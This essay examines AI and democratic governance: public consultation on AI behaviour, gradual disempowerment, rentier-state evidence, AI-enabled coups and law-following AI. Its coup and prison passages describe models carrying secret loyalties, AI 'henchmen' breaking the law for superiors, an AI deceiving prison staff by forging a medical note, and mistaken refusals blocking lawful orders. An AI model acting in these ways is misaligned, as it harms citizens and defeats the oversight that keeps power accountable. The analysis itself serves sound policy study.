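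OpenAI has consulted the public too. In 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In August 2025 it published the results of a survey in which more than 1,000 people from several countries judged possible answers to difficult requests. It compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed the document in some places where they differed. But OpenAI made the final decisions and did not adopt every change the survey suggested. For example, it kept its restrictions on political messages tailored to particular groups because of the risk of mass persuasion, which may well have been the right decision.

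Aviv Ovadya and colleagues designed the Democracy Levels framework to show such differences. It ranks arrangements by how much power an organisation has handed over. At the bottom, the organisation decides alone. A little higher, it consults people but can ignore them. Higher still, their decision is binding, and at the top the public also controls which questions come up and how the process works. The framework separately assesses the quality of a process, such as whether the participants are representative and well informed. Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's survey were fairly good processes near the bottom of the scale. Hasty, careless lawmaking by a legislature would be a bad process near the top.

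A company could choose to give the public more say over its AI model. For example, it could promise in advance to adopt whatever an assembly of randomly chosen people decided about how its chatbot treats teenagers, unless an independent panel found the decision dangerous or illegal. If the company put that promise in a published framework that a state could enforce, it could not drop the assembly's decision just because it was inconvenient.

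### Who could refuse the result?

Johannes Himmelreich doubts that companies should climb the scale at all. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he gives five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

1. Most AI systems do not exercise the kind of power that needs democratic approval.
2. Legislatures, courts and regulators already govern AI, so extra participation duplicates their work.
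3. Participation takes time and money, which creates injustices of its own.
4. Participants tend to overlook moral problems that are not in front of them.
5. Participation is a poor remedy for the injustices that make people ask for it.

He would rather make the administration that carries out public decisions more democratic. His third objection would apply, for example, to a company that holds a three-hour meeting on a weekday evening. A retired engineer is more likely to come than a cleaner with two jobs, and the company may then describe the engineer's opinions as the public's. Paying a random sample of people to attend reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some will still decline.

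Himmelreich's first two objections are convincing for most of what a chatbot does, such as its tone or how readily it gives recipes. They are weaker where a model affects people who never chose it. Participation is redundant only once existing institutions have dealt with the question, and in February 2026 Congress had no substantive rule on military uses of AI for a public assembly to duplicate. Still, his preference for better institutions over more meetings fits the Pentagon dispute well, because a thousand people on Polis could not have made Hegseth do anything.

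Henry Farrell, a political scientist, criticises consultation for giving people a voice without power. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, he and Hahrie Han argue that democracy depends on groups that can organise and act together, not just on better ways of collecting individual opinions. The people in Anthropic's experiment never met, had no leaders, and dispersed when the voting ended. If the company had discarded their list, they could not have gone on strike or run candidates against it. A trade union with a tenth as many members could have put more pressure on it. Farrell's argument suggests testing any consultation by asking what the participants could do if the company ignored them. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases, they could do little more than complain or stop using the product.

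The writer Andy Masley worries about nearly the opposite, that giving the public real control would let majorities override pluralism. Suppose 60% of voters wanted chatbots to refuse to criticize religion. A binding vote would impose this on the other 40%, including novelists and ex-believers, whereas competing companies could offer both a cautious chatbot and a blunt one. Many chatbot answers are more like books than laws, and a free society doesn't let voters decide which books people may read.

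Masley's objection is strongest for conversations that affect only the user. It can't be a general argument against public rules, because some limits have to be the same for everyone. If one company's model helps people build biological weapons, its rivals' caution won't stop them. A majority has to be able to impose those limits on a minority that disagrees, and courts have to make sure the majority doesn't use that power to silence opinions it dislikes.

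Polis reduces the danger Masley describes, but only by leaving the most divisive questions unanswered. Anthropic's experiment included one statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups to enter the public's constitution. A proposal to let the government search every American's records for signs of terrorism would probably have divided people in the same way. Polis would have dropped it, and Amodei and Hegseth would still have had to settle the dispute themselves.

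## Would a government run by AI still need its citizens?

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices, so a government that treats them badly enough risks strikes, mutinies and resignations. This gives people some influence between elections, and a little even under a dictator. If AI did most of the work, citizens could keep their votes and still lose that influence.

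### Why rulers need the people they rule

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states work roughly in people's interests partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, and partly because states need human labour and thought. They think this need may matter even more. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people. A state that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to open schools and extend political rights.

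Suppose taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue and a tenth of all workers go on strike. The government loses 8% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and taxes on wages supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 1% of its revenue.

Even dictators need people, at least to staff the secret police. They can't harm their soldiers' families too badly, because the army might overthrow them or stand aside while somebody else does.

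### How elections could continue but matter less

The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require an AI system to rebel, or anyone to plan a seizure of power. It has six steps:

1. Governments, economies and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts and because the institutions need human work.
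3. If AI replaces that work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. If enough institutions drift in this way, people may permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them.

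Governments would have ordinary reasons to let AI replace officials. Software costs less than officials, doesn't take bribes and doesn't object to orders on principle. A country that kept people in charge of defence or economic planning might also fall behind one that didn't.

Life might improve at first. Kulveit and colleagues expect lower crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Politicians would still officially make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Suppose voters elect a party that has promised gentler fraud checks on housing benefit. The new minister asks one system for options, a second for costs and a third for a draft regulation. All three advise her that gentler checks would be too expensive, and she has no staff left who could verify this. The checks stay as they were, although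 nobody has defied the voters.

Human civil servants have steered ministers like this for generations. A minister who distrusts them can at least consult people who learned the subject elsewhere. That becomes harder if all her possible advisers rely on the same few models.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Recent progress makes that assumption easier to accept for office work than for policing a street. The third step seems weaker, because people can have political influence without being useful to the state. Pensioners rarely serve in the army and many pay little tax, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers would make a defeated government leave. This is a good reply, but it implies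 that the state's need for people to enforce the rules matters more than its need for taxpayers.

### What happened in countries with oil

Some governments already live largely on money their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most get the money from oil. A ruler with oil revenue can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) sums up the theory as "no taxation, no representation".

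Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the evidence that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. Most earlier studies covered only a few decades and compared oil-rich countries with others, which may have differed in ways unrelated to oil. A country with a long history of weak institutions, for example, might have struggled to become democratic anyway. Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and used statistical models that account for each country's fixed characteristics to test whether a country became less democratic as its own resource wealth grew. They found no such pattern, and concluded that at most eight of 53 resource-reliant countries might have suffered politically.

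Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced $100 of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data provide little evidence about oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. After 1980, countries below the $100 threshold became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it, and at five times the rate when the threshold was $500.

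They also found a flaw in the analysis of the 53 countries. Most of those countries had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had made much more progress. Lall later reanalysed the data with a different treatment of missing values and also found that oil hindered democracy only after the nationalisations.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production*, studied what happens when oil income falls, using 36 countries whose production had declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend elsewhere.

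Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, because they can explain why Haber and Menaldo found no effect. But their evidence is mainly about whether dictatorships become democracies, and much less about whether established democracies collapse. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is. A country that already has fair elections and independent courts may therefore remain democratic if it shifts from taxing workers to taxing AI companies.

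Oil began to hold back democracy when governments nationalised it and captured the profits. If a few AI companies kept most of the profits from AI, the state might depend on those companies rather than become independent, and might listen to them more than to voters. A government with advanced enough AI also might not need human soldiers and police, which the oil states still needed.

### When nobody refuses an order

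An official who receives an unlawful order can refuse, resign, leak it to a journalist or work slowly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. They describe three dangers. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty before others use it. And a small group could have sole access to the most capable systems.

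This danger is more sudden than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it comes from AI systems that obey. A system that did exactly what the president wanted would be safe for the president but could still be dangerous for citizens.

When many officials share in a decision, it is hard to blame any one of them for a bad outcome, but it is also hard to do something terrible without someone objecting. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 100 obey is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Now suppose 100 copies of one model do the work, and there is a 5% chance that the model's training leads it to refuse. If the copies all behave alike, there is a 95% chance that all of them obey. Real officials influence one another, so 0.6% is too low, but the difference between the two figures is very large.

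Human refusal is a much weaker safeguard in everyday administration. Australian officials sent the Robodebt letters for years, and Dutch officials applied the ruinous repayment rule. They had families to support, and each letter probably looked routine. Refusal is more likely to stop a coup, because an order to arrest the opposition doesn't look routine, and one leak may be enough to warn everyone else.

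Replacing officials with AI can also remove the person whom a victim would sue. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, describes a hypothetical prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine. The prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. In America he can sue the warden for violating his rights, and the state will probably pay the damages for her. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, he could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the relevant statute. He could not sue the staff, because the system had deceived them, and the state might be immune. A legislature could solve this part of the problem by letting prisoners sue the state directly. But compensation would not restore his sight, so it would be better if the system never forged the note.

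### Software that obeys the law first

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to their superiors only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this helps their superiors and the risk seems worthwhile. A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Human officials have reason to fear prison and other consequences for themselves, but a henchman would obey the law only to keep its boss out of trouble.

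The proposal borrows from the law of agency, under which an employee has no duty to carry out an illegal instruction. The law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "legal actors" rather than legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to a partial precedent in Spain, whose law recognises certain entities without legal personality. Joanna Bryson's warning about liability shields also applies, since a government agency might try to blame an AI agent that had its own duties. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep the people and organisations behind the AI agent liable too.

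One proposal would require anyone who wants to use an agent in a sensitive government job to show beforehand that it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, also say it is essential to verify this before giving agents government power. An agent that passes a test may still behave differently when the stakes are real or when somebody has given it a hidden loyalty, so inspectors would need to keep testing it in use.

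*Law-Following AI* would require AI agents to obey central laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, but not every minor rule. It leaves open which other laws should count, and it would let agents take some legal risks, as human officials do. It also considers keeping AI agents out of government altogether, but doubts that this is wise, because the public would miss out on better services, foreign rivals might not hold back, and the state may need AI to supervise the AI that companies build.

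Anthropic has tried something similar with its own model. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, the company observes that people who seized power illegitimately needed many helpers. It wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to take part, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained the power fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution absolutely forbids Claude from helping in the most flagrant cases.

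The document also says that Claude should usually resist by raising a concern or declining to continue, rather than by taking drastic action, because it may lack context, be unable to check what people tell it, or be the target of a trick. This is sensible, because a system that locks a minister out of her department has taken power itself, while one that declines an order leaves people to decide what happens next.

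### Who interprets the law, and who corrects a mistake?

An order to cancel an election would be easy to recognise as unlawful. Suppose a minister orders an AI system to stop benefits in a region where protesters have blocked the roads. The government's lawyers believe an emergency statute allows it, and no court has ruled. If the system always accepts the government's reading, it will refuse very few orders. If it relies on its own reading, the result depends partly on how a company trained it. Waiting for a court could take months.

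No rule handles this case perfectly. The system could follow existing court rulings and refuse only when no competent lawyer could defend the order. It could report doubtful orders to a judge and wait for an answer when the harm would be hard to undo, as it would be if a whole region's rent money stopped. Under this rule, the system might not have refused to carry out Robodebt, since averaging probably looked defensible at first, but an early report to a judge could have saved people years of false debts.

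Mistaken refusals would also be common. Suppose a government's systems receive ten million orders a year, ten of them flagrant abuses. If the systems refuse nine of the abuses and wrongly refuse one in every thousand lawful orders, they will block about 10,000 lawful orders. Somebody would have to approve those quickly, especially if they concern an ambulance or an evacuation.

One solution is to let a human official carry out an order that an AI has refused, under her own name and with a copy sent to an independent inspector. A minister who wanted to abuse his power would then need an official's signature, and the official could refuse or leak the order. But if one signature could authorize thousands of actions, a single loyal official would be enough. Orders to use force against citizens or interfere with an election should therefore need a judge's approval as well. Legislatures could also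 reserve a few jobs for people, such as counting votes and making arrests, so that a government that had lost an election would need many human accomplices to stay in office. This would cost more than full automation, but a country can choose to accept that cost.

Refusals also give power to whoever designs them. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution", because a state's constitution divides the power to write, enforce and interpret laws among different people. Anthropic writes, applies and interprets its own document, and can revise it. The company also told reporters that models for the American military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The systems most useful in a coup may therefore lack the safeguard of refusal.

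*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review Online*, observes that the document treats an AI's refusal as conscientious objection, an idea people normally reserve for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. But a refusal can protect the public whether or not the AI has a conscience. A bigger problem is that copies of one model share whatever its developer got wrong, whereas thousands of soldiers would each judge an order by their own conscience. A government that used models from several companies would be somewhat safer, though the companies may train them on similar material.

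A developer that supplies a government becomes a kind of constitutional actor. It can't avoid this by building a model that obeys every order, because that would favour whoever is in office. The best answer is for the legislature to decide which orders government systems must refuse and for courts to interpret the list. The company would train the model to follow the list, and auditors independent of both the company and the minister would test whether it does.

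That arrangement fails if the legislature helps a leader entrench his power. Claude's constitution addresses this by letting Claude give weight to checks and balances even when the law no longer requires them. This rule might stop a tyrant who had rewritten the law, but it also lets a company's view of good government override an elected parliament's. In government systems, it should apply only in extreme cases, such as cancelling elections or imprisoning the opposition. For anything less, a company can write limits into its contract and refuse to drop them, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The government can then look for another supplier.

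### AI on the citizens' side

Citizens can use AI too, and it may help them most where officials have relied on nobody having time to read what they publish. If a council publishes 5,000 pages a month and a volunteer reads 30 pages an hour, she needs about 167 hours to read them all. A model can read them the same day and list the contracts that went to a councillor's relatives. She still has to check the list, but she can do that in an evening.

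*Building Political Superintelligence* bases its optimism partly on a study of American newspapers by the economists James Snyder and David Strömberg. Where newspapers gave politicians more coverage, voters knew more about their candidates and their representatives worked harder. Many people might get a similar benefit from an AI system that followed their representatives for them.

AI could also help people discover that they share a problem. Robodebt's victims had to fight their debts one at a time. If a few hundred of them had used an AI system to compare their letters, it could have detected that the department had assigned many of them an unchanging fortnightly income, which people with irregular work almost never have. A lawyer could then have challenged the method itself, perhaps years before the government gave it up.

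The quality of the help depends on the model's sources. In Japan, researchers found that AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read the party's website but had little access to established newspapers. Groups of agents can also govern badly. In an experiment the essay describes, agents with different goals wrote a constitution and expanded it from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, but got almost nothing done.

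A government can also use AI to answer its critics. If an agency sends a persuasive twenty-page reply to every complaint, citizens will need AI just to read the replies, and a judge may struggle to tell which side is right. The government also holds the original records, so citizens need a legal right to see them as well as better tools. Mill worried that people who have nothing to do in politics stop caring about it. Someone whose AI agent reads the council papers, writes the objection and files it may learn less than a neighbour who spent an hour at the meeting.

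Scrutiny can't fully replace the influence that people have when a government needs their work. Even conclusive proof that a minister broke the law achieves nothing if courts can't enforce a judgment and voters can't remove the minister. While courts and voters still have those powers, easier scrutiny gives judges better evidence and voters better reasons for their choices. It would also help people notice early if a government was replacing the officials who might refuse to help it stay in power.
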